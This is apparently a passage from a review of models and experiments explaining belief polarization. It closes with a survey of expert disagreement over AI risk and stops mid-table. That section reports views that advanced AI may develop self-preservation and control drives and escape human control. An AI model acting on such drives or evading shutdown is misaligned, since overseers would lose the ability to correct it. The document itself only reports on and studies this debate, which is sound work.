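As in the one-question model, true beliefs became less common as m rose, mostly because the group with the false belief grew towards half of the community. The one exception came when the community was already split and m rose from 0 to 0.71. This slightly increased the share of true beliefs, probably because slower learning made agents less likely to settle on a mistake.

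### When the first belief is a social identity

Agents in the already divided community never revise their first belief, so it could also stand for a political party, a race or any other identity that affects whom people trust. The model then shows how opinions on a factual question can come to follow party lines even though nothing about either party favours one answer.

This reading assumes that people trust those who share their identity more. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) ran simulations with and without this assumption. They gave each of 100 agents one of two arbitrary labels. The agents exchanged opinions on several yes-or-no issues and trusted each other more after agreeing. When agents ignored the labels, they usually formed two camps unrelated to the labels. When enough agents favoured opinions from agents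 with their own label, the camps divided by label. When only half of the agents had this bias and it was strong, trust followed the labels but opinions did not.

The existence of an identity is therefore not enough to divide opinion. However, the agents in this study cannot test who is right. Like the agents in Laputa, they also store opinions and trust separately after each message, so some of the polarization may come from the same double counting.

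### Judging a claim by its source or by its content

*The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* (Jansson and Hattiangadi, 2025) distinguishes two ways to decide whether to accept a claim. In content filtering, people reject a claim if it conflicts with what they already believe. In source filtering, they accept a claim if they find its source credible, which they do if the source's beliefs are consistent with their own. Jansson explains in Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) that when people can't easily check a claim, "it becomes natural to instead ask whether you trust the person saying it".

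Whether people judge a claim by its content or its source matters most when the questions are unrelated. A claim about taxes neither supports nor contradicts a belief about vaccines, so its content gives no reason to link the two. But someone who considers the source may accept the claim because they think the speaker is right about vaccines.

In Jansson and Hattiangadi's simulations, source filtering quickly produced two dominant groups with opposite beliefs on every topic, including topics unrelated at the start. Content filtering could also divide agents, but their beliefs then followed existing logical or factual links. Jansson's earlier conference abstract, *Trust-based cultural transmission can form polarising group identities* (2024), reported that content filtering polarized agents only when the beliefs were inherently linked.

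Source filtering also meant that evidence for one belief increased support for the beliefs that had become associated with it. A group that is right about vaccines could in this way spread a baseless view about something else.

This supports Weatherall and O'Connor's result with a different kind of agent, which adopts other agents' beliefs instead of updating on their data. It doesn't show that judging sources is the only way to link unrelated beliefs. In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), associations between unrelated concepts arise from social interaction and each person's wish to keep their own beliefs coherent.

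### Factions among people who see the same evidence

Beliefs can also line up without distrust between people if the questions are linked. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, studied Bayesian agents who receive the same evidence, agree on how the questions are related, and differ only in their initial credences.

In one example, the agents want to know whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer works. If the barometer works, it reads "low" with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is not. If the barometer is systematically wrong, these probabilities are reversed. The barometer plays the same role as the laboratory that might have swapped its labels.

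Suppose three people see a "low" reading. Bayes' rule changes their credences as follows:

| | Pressure is low: before | After | Barometer works: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the barometer | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Distrusts the barometer | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Has mixed views | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The first two people move apart on both questions. The third was at first fairly sure that the pressure was low and that the barometer was wrong, but the reading makes this combination unlikely, so this person becomes less sure of both. As mixed views become harder to hold, people gather around the two remaining combinations. Freeborn found two clusters in a simulated population of 40. Adding questions about the barometer's type and whether that type is reliable produced four clusters.

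The three people also agree more than before on the claim that the pressure is low if and only if the barometer works. The first two have raised its probability from 0.56 to 0.92, and the third from 0.32 to 0.81. Freeborn proves that people who agree on how the questions are linked should always expect shared evidence to bring their overall beliefs closer in this sense. If their opinions on individual questions spread apart, those opinions should therefore line up.

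Danenberg gives an even simpler case with two political issues, each of which has a liberal and a conservative answer. A liberal assigns probability 3/8 to both liberal answers being correct, 1/8 to both conservative answers being correct, and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures, so each liberal answer has a probability of 5/8. Then everyone learns that the two issues have the same kind of answer, but not which kind. This rules out the mixtures and raises the liberal's credence in each liberal answer to 3/4. A conservative with the opposite starting credences moves just as far the other way.

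Both examples require people to think the questions are connected, so these models can't explain bundles of truly unrelated beliefs. But some questions may only look unrelated. Freeborn suggests that opinions on climate change and vaccines could both depend on whether a person thinks scientists are trustworthy. Bayesian agents would agree again if they had enough evidence to settle every question, including whether scientists are trustworthy. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* raises another difficulty, that ideological sorting often changes people's beliefs in ways they could have predicted, as in G. A. Cohen's case, and standard Bayesian updating rules out such predictable changes.

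### Common causes, and how to test for them

A background belief about scientists is one example of a common cause, a single factor that shapes a person's opinions on many subjects. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* describes two better-known proposals. The cognitive scientist George Lakoff argues that American conservatives think of government as a strict father and progressives think of it as a nurturing parent, and that their opinions on taxes, guns and the environment follow from this. Other researchers point to personality traits, such as authoritarianism or a dislike of uncertainty.

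Weatherall and O'Connor accept that common causes may explain some factions. Their model shows only that factions can form without a common cause, which is not evidence that any real faction formed that way.

If disagreements line up because of a common cause, the same beliefs should go together each time history is rerun, because the cause favours particular answers. If they line up because of trust, the same two groups could easily end up with each other's beliefs.

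Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this with an experiment on 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans. They randomly divided the participants into ten separate "worlds" and asked them about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. Participants in eight of the worlds, but not the other two, could see which party had been more likely to agree with each statement so far.

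Seeing this information more than doubled the differences between the parties, but the parties did not take the same sides in every world. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. Which positions went together also varied, and the correlation between two issues in one world explained on average only 3 percent of the variation in their correlation in another. The positions of the first ten people to answer predicted well how the parties would later divide.

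In a second experiment, 2,310 people first had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would agree more. This weakened the influence of earlier answers. The opinions of people who had seen no party information now predicted the outcome better than the first ten answers did. Macy and colleagues conclude that the parties' sides become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal to each party.

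The experiments show that arbitrary bundles can form among real people. They fit the reading in which the first belief is an identity, because the participants already belonged to parties. But they don't show that distrust of evidence was responsible, since participants saw only which party agreed and may have wanted to side with their own. Macy and colleagues also limited the influence of ideology by choosing issues on which people had few existing opinions, so older disputes may be different.

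Nobody can rerun the history of a real dispute, but comparing communities that have little contact with each other is a close substitute. If the same beliefs go together in many of these communities, a common cause is more likely. If the combinations differ between communities, local patterns of trust are a better explanation.

Seeing what happens after evidence settles one of the questions would also help distinguish these explanations. If Ian and Lena came to agree about the vaccine, the distance between them would fall from 1.08 to 0.4. With m = 2, Lena would stop ignoring Ian's data on B and give his next report a weight of 0.2. If a shared ideology or personality trait had produced both disagreements, settling the vaccine question would not change their disagreement about B. Freeborn's agents would also revise their other beliefs, but immediately, without waiting for new data from the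 other camp.

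## What else could produce the same split?

Lena stops listening to Ian because of a rule about trust, but a community could split into the same two camps for other reasons, some of which involve no distrust. The cause matters because it affects what evidence the split leaves and how the camps respond to more data or more contact with each other.

### Reading the same data differently

Agents in the bandit model all agree on what a result would imply about B, but real researchers often disagree about what their results imply. Ignaz Semmelweis thought his figures were strong evidence that handwashing by doctors prevented deaths from childbed fever, but most of the medical profession thought they showed very little. The two sides disagreed about the diagnostic value of the figures, which is how strongly the figures favour one hypothesis over another.

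Disagreement of this kind can split a community in which everyone sees and accepts every result. Suppose researchers are testing a hypothesis H, which is true. Each data point is a 1 or a 0. They all know that 70 percent would be 1s if H were false, but they disagree about how common 1s would be if H were true. The correct figure is 50 percent. Each researcher discusses this figure only with colleagues whose figure and credence in H are both close to their own, much as in the bounded-confidence model. They then adopt the average figure of those they talked to and use it to re-evaluate all the past data.

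Wilma has the correct figure, Luke's is too low, and Heidi's is too high. All three start with a credence of 0.5 in H, and half of the data points are 1s.

| | Wilma | Luke | Heidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s expected if H is true | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Credence in H after 6 data points | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Credence in H after 20 data points | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Luke and Heidi both take the data as evidence against H, because a result of 50 percent fits the 70 percent they expect if H is false better than it fits their own figures. Suppose each will talk to anyone whose figure is within 35 percentage points of their own and whose credence is within 0.4. After six data points, Wilma can talk to both others. Luke's figure rises to 35 percent and Heidi's falls to 65 percent. With these figures, the same six results favour H, and both credences rise to 0.56. All three can now talk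 to each other, and they settle on 50 percent.

If the first experiment has 20 data points instead, Wilma's credence differs from the others' by 0.79 and she no longer talks to them. Luke and Heidi agree about H, but their figures are 60 points apart, so they don't talk to each other either. Nobody's figure changes, and further data make Wilma more certain that H is true and the other two more certain that it is false.

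Larger experiments cause this harm only under certain conditions. If Luke and Heidi were willing to talk despite the 60-point gap, their average would be the correct 50 percent, and they would end up agreeing with Wilma even after a large experiment. If nobody talked to anyone with a noticeably different figure, small experiments wouldn't help. In simulations with 50 agents, more data per round clearly lowered the rate of correct consensus only when agents tolerated differences of about 20 to 40 percentage points and their initial figures were widely spread. Most of the drop came between 5 and 25 data points per round. With small experiments, however, agreement could take longer, and the whole community sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

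The model is optimistic in one respect, because its agents' errors roughly cancel out. If a whole field shared a mistaken assumption, talking more would not correct it.

One could recognize this mechanism by asking each side how likely a result would be if H were true and if it were false. Wilma and Luke would give different answers, while Ian and Lena would agree on the answers but Lena would doubt that Ian's result was real. In the Lyme dispute, both camps might accept that treated macaques still tested positive but disagree about what this implies for patients.

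### Meeting mostly like-minded people

People who trust each other and read evidence the same way can still be divided if they hear different evidence. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, studied how this depends on homophily, the tendency to interact with similar people. They simulated 100 Bayesian agents assessing a claim that is in fact true. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence for or against the claim and is told the probability that this evidence is correct. This probability averages 59 percent, so about 41 of the 100 agents initially lean the wrong way.

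At each step, an agent is more likely to meet a partner with a similar credence. The chance of meeting a given partner is proportional to (1 − d)^h, where d is the distance between their credences and h, which runs from 0 to 10, is the strength of homophily. The partner then shares up to k pieces of evidence, choosing the best on each side in proportion to their own credence. For example, a partner with a credence of 0.8 who can share ten pieces would share eight for the claim and two against.

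Sharing more evidence can do harm because people are more likely to meet those who share their views. If an agent's first piece of evidence lowered her credence to 0.41, one more piece of the same kind would lower it to 0.33, and five more would lower it to 0.10. With h at 10 and a credence of 0.33, she is about one twentieth as likely to meet a given person at 0.59 as a given person who shares her view exactly. At 0.10, she is about one eight-hundredth as likely. One long conversation with a like-minded person can therefore leave her with little chance of getting the evidence that would correct her.

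In the simulations, agents converged on the truth when they could exchange a lot of evidence and homophily was low. When they could exchange a lot of evidence but homophily was high, the population split into two opposed groups. Stein and colleagues also measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy agents achieved. For agents who started out wrong, the standardized effect of greater capacity to exchange evidence was 0.17 and that of homophily was −0.47, with an interaction of −0.17. By these estimates, extra capacity has no effect on this group when homophily is one standard deviation above its average, and harms it beyond that. Agents who started out right still benefit at that level.

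Even under the worst conditions, exchanging evidence usually made the population somewhat more accurate, and the harm was smaller when the initial evidence was better. The splits may also be temporary, because contact between the camps becomes rare but remains possible, and Stein and colleagues ended each run after 1,000 interactions in which nobody changed sides.

If selective contact explains a division, the two camps should know different things, and people should change their minds when they see the other camp's evidence. Lena has heard all of Ian's results, so selective contact can't explain her case. It is more plausible where much of the evidence is clinical experience that never reaches a journal.

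### Forgetting what doesn't fit

Nobody can keep a whole literature in mind, and people may come to disagree because of what they forget. Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, modelled groups of 50 agents who exchange reasons for and against a claim. Each reason has a fixed weight, and agents believe whichever side has more weight among the reasons they remember. When one agent shares a reason, the whole group hears it. There are 500 reasons, but agents with limited memories can hold only seven at a time.

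Agents who need to forget a reason might drop one at random or drop the weakest. "Coherence-minded" agents instead work out which view their reasons support when taken together, including the new one, and drop the weakest reason against that view.

Suppose Ian and Lena are coherence-minded and can each remember three reasons. Ian remembers two reasons for treatment B, with weights of 2.0 and 0.5, and one against it with a weight of 1.5, so his balance is +1.0. Lena remembers two reasons against B, with weights of 2.0 and 0.6, and one for it with a weight of 1.4, so hers is −1.2. Both then hear a new reason against B with a weight of 0.8. Ian's four reasons still favour B slightly, so he drops the weaker reason against it, which is the new one. Lena drops her only reason for B. Next, both hear a new reason for B with a weight of 0.9. Ian drops his remaining reason against B, and Lena drops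 the new one. They have heard the same two new reasons, but Ian's balance has risen to +3.4 and Lena's has fallen to −3.4.

Coherence-minded forgetting led to polarization, but random forgetting and dropping the least important reasons did not, according to Penn Today's *polarization can happen even when rational people listen each other*. Groups with unlimited memory converged on a shared set of reasons after 61,291 steps on average, while groups that forgot at random converged after 3,633.

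Singer and colleagues argue that coherence-minded forgetting is rational for people with limited memories. This is doubtful if people know how they forget. Lena's memory would end up one-sided even if the reasons she had heard were evenly balanced, so a careful agent in her position would correct for the reasons she had probably forgotten.

People divided by limited memory should struggle to recall good arguments for the other side, and a complete written list of the reasons should bring them closer together. Scientists already have such lists in review articles, so limited memory probably explains divisions in juries and political discussions better than those in well-documented research fields.

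### Competing for support

The agents in all these models want only the truth. *Bad polarization in structurally cohesive communities* (Michelini, Polizzi and Vilone, 2025) models agents who also want social support. Each agent divides a limited amount of support among like-minded neighbours. Agents look at only part of the evidence so that they can form the belief that will win them the most support.

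A small group can then be more attractive than a large one. Suppose each person has one unit of support and divides it equally among the people they support. A researcher who agrees with four colleagues in the majority, each supporting ten people, receives 0.4 units. If two other colleagues hold a minority view and have nobody else to support, the researcher would receive two units by joining them.

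Michelini and colleagues call the result "bad polarization" because part of the community, consistently a minority, rejects a belief that the evidence overwhelmingly supports. Such splits are more frequent in highly connected communities, presumably because members of the majority must share each colleague's support with more people.

Social pressure can also divide a community through conformity. In Weatherall and O'Connor's *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), agents want to conform with their neighbours, and stable splits can occur when a network contains close-knit subgroups, whereas competition for support can produce a split without them.

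If competition for support explains a real division, people's opinions should change when their prospects of support change, for example when they move to another department, even if they learn nothing new about the question.

### Suspecting the other side of copying

Three witnesses who saw an event separately provide better evidence than three people who all read about it in the same newspaper. People who disagree about which witnesses are independent can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same testimony, even if they think every witness is equally reliable.

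Suppose three doctors say that B is better and three others say that it is worse. Everyone agrees that a doctor's judgment is right 80 percent of the time. Three independent judgments in favour of B multiply the odds that B is better by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If two of those doctors are repeating the third, the three judgments together multiply the odds only by 4. Two listeners start with a credence of 0.5 that B is better. One thinks that B's supporters are independent and its critics are copying each other, so she multiplies the odds by 64/4, or 16, and ends at 0.94. The other believes the reverse and ends at 0.06.

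The philosopher Jürgen Landes presented proofs and simulations on this mechanism at a workshop in December 2025. His main result, as Casini (2026) reports in *Bayesian Epistemology in the Age of Disinformation, Bologna, 4–5 December*, was that disagreement about the dependence of each group's sources is enough to polarize groups, even if nobody thinks one group is less reliable than the other. The result held across a wide range of numbers of agents and levels of reliability.

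People may suspect their opponents of copying because they disagree with them. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) models a listener who hears three sources make the same claim. Each source either knows the truth or answers at random. Dependent sources are all of the same kind, so they are more likely than independent ones to agree on something false. A listener who finds the claim implausible therefore has more reason to think the sources are dependent. If every other prior is one half, a listener who initially gave the claim a credence of 0.9 will think there is a 57 percent chance that the sources are dependent, while one who gave it 0.1 will think there is a 67 percent chance.

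That difference is modest, but it would make listeners give less weight to groups they disagree with, as O'Connor and Weatherall's trust rule does. But this discount depends on how the sources are related, so someone who suspects the other camp's members of copying one another should change their mind after learning that they worked separately. Lena would not, because she discounts each report individually.

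Hahn (2023) points out in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* that real people, like the agents in Laputa, usually can't tell how much their sources depend on one another. Few people know the structure of their social network beyond their immediate contacts, so they are likely to count some evidence more than once.

### How much depends on what agents share?

The models also differ in what agents tell each other, which makes it hard to know what causes their different results. Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025) compares three kinds of communication in one simulation. Groups of ten agents investigated a true claim for 100 rounds, and each agent collected one result per round. Agents either shared their results, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours' beliefs, or gave testimony, saying only whether they thought the claim was true.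 Listeners treated each piece of testimony like another experimental result. A fourth version had no communication.

| | All agents read evidence correctly | Some agents misread evidence, and the evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing results | Most accurate | Less accurate than no communication |
| Averaging beliefs | More accurate than no communication | Most accurate |
| Giving testimony | Least accurate | Least accurate |

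Testimony did badly because neighbours repeated early mistakes back to each other, as in the simulations by Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow. Whole groups sometimes became certain that the true claim was false.

When agents misread the evidence, sharing results failed because more evidence strengthened their mistakes. In these runs, each agent had a fixed bias that multiplied its odds by between 0.90 and 1.11 with every result. If 55 percent of results favour the truth, each result multiplies an unbiased agent's odds by about 1.02 on average, which is too little to outweigh the stronger biases against the truth. About 40 percent of agents would become less confident in the truth as results came in, and faster if colleagues sent them more results. Luke and Heidi had the same problem. Averaging helps because the biases point in both directions and partly cancel out.

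These results make it risky to apply one model's conclusions to another. For example, O'Connor and Weatherall's agents share data, while the agents in Laputa give testimony, so the two models could polarize for different reasons even though both involve distrust. Assaad concludes that a single model can show how a kind of communication might affect a group, but not how scientists in general should communicate. This comparison also kept the agents' trust in each other fixed, so it doesn't show how agreement-weighted trust would affect each kind of communication.

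### Which of these do people show?

Experiments provide some support for the idea that people trust those who agree with them. In some experiments by Collins and colleagues, participants read expected or unexpected claims from more or less reliable sources, then judged either the claim or the source. In another, the researchers did not mention reliability and tested whether people found a source's second claim more convincing after an expected first claim. Participants used a source's reliability to judge its claims, and they also used the claims to judge its reliability without being told to.

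This fits the Bayesian models of trust better than Lena's behaviour, because she discounts Ian for what he believes rather than for what he reports.

A 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues came closer to testing trust based on a person's beliefs. Participants learned other people's political opinions and how well those people could sort geometric shapes, then chose whose advice to take on the sorting. They tended to think that people who shared their politics were better at the task, and gave those people's advice more weight even when they had good reason not to. This resembles Lena judging Ian's data on B partly by his view of a vaccine.

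Evidence about scientists is scarcer. Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that scientists rated the quality of research reports higher when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. The effect was stronger among those with strong beliefs. Koehler also noted that a Bayesian might be able to defend this pattern, since a surprising result gives some reason to suspect an error.

A better-known study by Charles Lord and colleagues, published in 1979, found something similar among people who supported or opposed capital punishment. As Hahn describes it, each participant read one study suggesting that capital punishment deterred crime and another suggesting that it did not. Participants found the study that agreed with them more convincing and more readily saw flaws in the other. Both groups then became more confident of their original view. However, Young and colleagues cite four later studies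 as evidence that attitudes rarely move apart in such experiments. People may well be more critical of evidence they dislike without becoming more extreme after reading it.

Young and colleagues also tested perceived dependence, in an experiment with 351 British participants. The participants read about politicians accused of scandals such as tax evasion. Three commentators said the politician was guilty, and three said the politician was innocent. The commentators in one group had very similar backgrounds, ideologies and sources of information, while those in the other group differed greatly from one another in these respects.

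The more diverse group moved participants' beliefs by an average of 9.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the more similar group by 3.9. Overall, belief in the politician's guilt rose by 2.9 points when the commentators who said "innocent" were the similar ones, and fell by 8.0 points when those who said "guilty" were. So people who disagree about which side is more independent could change their beliefs in opposite directions. But participants were told how similar the commentators were, and the experiment did not test whether people see their political opponents as less independent than their allies.

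Other experiments suggest that several mechanisms operate at once. *Group Identity and Belief Formation* reports experiments with a representative sample of Americans during the 2020 presidential election. Participants started with biased beliefs, avoided information from the other political group, and gave new information too little weight relative to their existing beliefs. Making the sources less noticeable halved this avoidance. The results support both selective contact and distrust as explanations, and suggest that people choose what to read partly by who produced it.

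Newer evidence is mixed on how far group loyalty distorts beliefs. Casini's workshop report also describes experiments by Greta Sanna in which American partisans often responded to corrections much as Bayes' rule predicts. Their apparent stubbornness came mostly from strong prior beliefs. But *'Us versus Them'* (Schwerter 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 13,000 Americans in which thinking about a social group they saw as a threat changed their political beliefs, including their answers to factual questions. They received no new information, so neither distrust of evidence nor different readings of it could explain the change.

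The experiments show that people judge sources by agreement, but not that this habit produces lasting splits among scientists. Most tested members of the public, often on political subjects, and measured opinions over minutes instead of years. O'Connor and Weatherall's model assumes that scientists discount a colleague's data because of the colleague's opinion on the same question, but none of the experiments measured how far they do this.

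### Telling the mechanisms apart

One could try to distinguish these mechanisms by changing how a community works. The table gives the expected effects of hiding who produced each piece of evidence, collecting more of the same kind of data, and mixing members of the two camps. Simulations support the predictions for more data under different readings and under selective contact, and the prediction for mixing the camps under competition for support. Most of the other predictions are inferences from each model's rules.

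| Mechanism | If sources are hidden | If data are increased | If groups are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-weighted trust | The split shrinks, because listeners can't discount evidence by its author | Little change once the camps have stopped trusting each other | Little change, because everyone already hears everyone |
| Different readings of evidence | Little change | The split can grow if people discuss their readings only with those who have fairly similar ones | The split shrinks if people discuss how to interpret the data and their errors cancel out |
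| Selective contact | The split shrinks if people can no longer choose sources by their views | The split grows if homophily is high and shrinks if it is low | The split shrinks |
| Limited memory | Little change | Little change, because people forget what doesn't fit | Little change, because everyone already hears every reason |
| Competition for support | Little change, unless people's beliefs are hidden too | Little change if people can still choose which evidence to look at | Splits may become more common |
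| Perceived dependence | The split shrinks if people can't tell which camp a source belongs to | Little change if the new reports seem to be copies | The split shrinks if people learn that the other camp's members reached their views separately |

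## How are experts divided over AI risk, and what happened when the sides were made to talk?

Experts are divided over AI risk in two ways that people often treat as one. First, some experts think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe for humanity, while others think this is very unlikely. Second, researchers who want to prevent harm from AI are split into two groups. Those in "AI safety" mostly study how to keep very capable systems under control, while those in "AI ethics" mostly study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination.

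The two divisions overlap, because many ethics researchers doubt that AI will escape human control. But an engineer who wants to build AI as fast as possible may doubt it too, while disagreeing with the ethics researchers about most other things.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Prominent researchers differ widely on the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99 percent in 2024, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun had put it below 1 percent in 2023. Many people fall between these extremes. Field (2025) cites both estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, along with a survey of thousands of AI authors in which roughly 40 percent saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes.

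LeCun and Yampolskiy have explained their reasoning in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reconstructed the two arguments in *Why They Disagree*. LeCun expects very capable AI to arrive gradually, which leaves time to build safeguards. He also thinks that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that good AI systems would counter harmful ones. For example, a personal AI assistant could block manipulation attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

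Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of AI, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of errors for a hundred years or more, even as it modified itself. An error that wiped out humanity would leave no second chance. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

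Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract arguments like these from 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. They then paired the optimistic arguments with pessimistic arguments from other speakers. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs.

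| Subject of the underlying disagreement | Share of disagreements | Share expected from what the speakers talked about |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The speakers talked a lot about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. Twelve speakers made the pessimists' most common argument, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Ten optimists replied, in effect, that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near term. Others argued that AI would lack the drives that might make it dangerous, because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

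Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. But guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and they may not say in public everything that convinces them.

### A survey of AI researchers

Field looked for similar patterns among less famous researchers by emailing 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. About one in ten responded. Of these 111 respondents, two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

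The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can turn them off if they misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

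| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
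| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Their average on each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field ran the survey.

The clusters are sets of beliefs that tend to go together, and they don't sort the respondents into cleanly separate groups. Since 43 percent called catastrophic risks overstated and 77 percent said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements.

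Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew this term well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

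Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each participant a short text, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the survey was too small to show whether the warnings had any effect.

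Some of the respondents' written comments show how differently they see the subject. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" A third thought the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, a concern closer to those of AI ethics.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

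AI safety owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roytburg and Miller summarize their positions in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Bostrom thinks the outcome of building superintelligent AI could be so good or so bad that research on controlling it must come first. Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction.

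AI ethics researchers trace harm to the societies and institutions that build and use AI. They ask whose interests a system serves and work on fairness, accountability and transparency. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying people's gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

The conflict between the groups became more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who study harms from AI objected that the letter emphasized speculative risks over damage the industry was already causing.

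*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints of each side. Ethics researchers say that safety researchers invent probabilities without evidence, come from a narrow range of backgrounds, and draw money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. They also say that talk of extinction helps technology companies by making their products seem powerful. Safety researchers say that their critics dismiss the danger without sound arguments and often resort to ridicule. They worry that if AI might soon escape control, fixing only its present faults could be futile.

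In a study presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Roytburg and Miller measured how separately the AI safety and AI ethics communities work. They started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They selected papers by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. A paper counted as purely safety or purely ethics if all its keywords came from one list.

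| | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Few papers cover both safety and ethics, but half of the authors with more than one paper have worked on both. Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of co-author ties join people from the same community. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. These three figures are consistent only if every tie is within safety, within ethics or between the two, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If people chose co-authors without regard to community, about half of these ties would be within a community,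 so the separation is real, though easy to overstate.

The same applies to the claim that a few people connect the communities. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore arises because some researchers have many co-authors, whatever their subject. Only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the co-author network, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels, which is a clearer sign of separation.

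Co-authorship doesn't reveal what people believe, and researchers in different specialities may seldom write together even if they agree. Bristow and colleagues argue that the supposed split into two camps is partly false. Both groups think that companies don't take responsibility for AI seriously enough, both worry about competitive pressure, and they support many of the same policies. There are also more than two camps, including people who want to accelerate AI, security professionals and advocates of open-source software. People on either side of the extinction question may hold the same opinions on open-source AI or the concentration of corporate power.

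Bristow and colleagues attribute the disagreement between safety and ethics researchers partly to how probable each group thinks uncontrollable AI is and partly to a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize the people who bear the heaviest burdens.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

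The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought people with opposing views on AI risk together. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. The institute rewarded them for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

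Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
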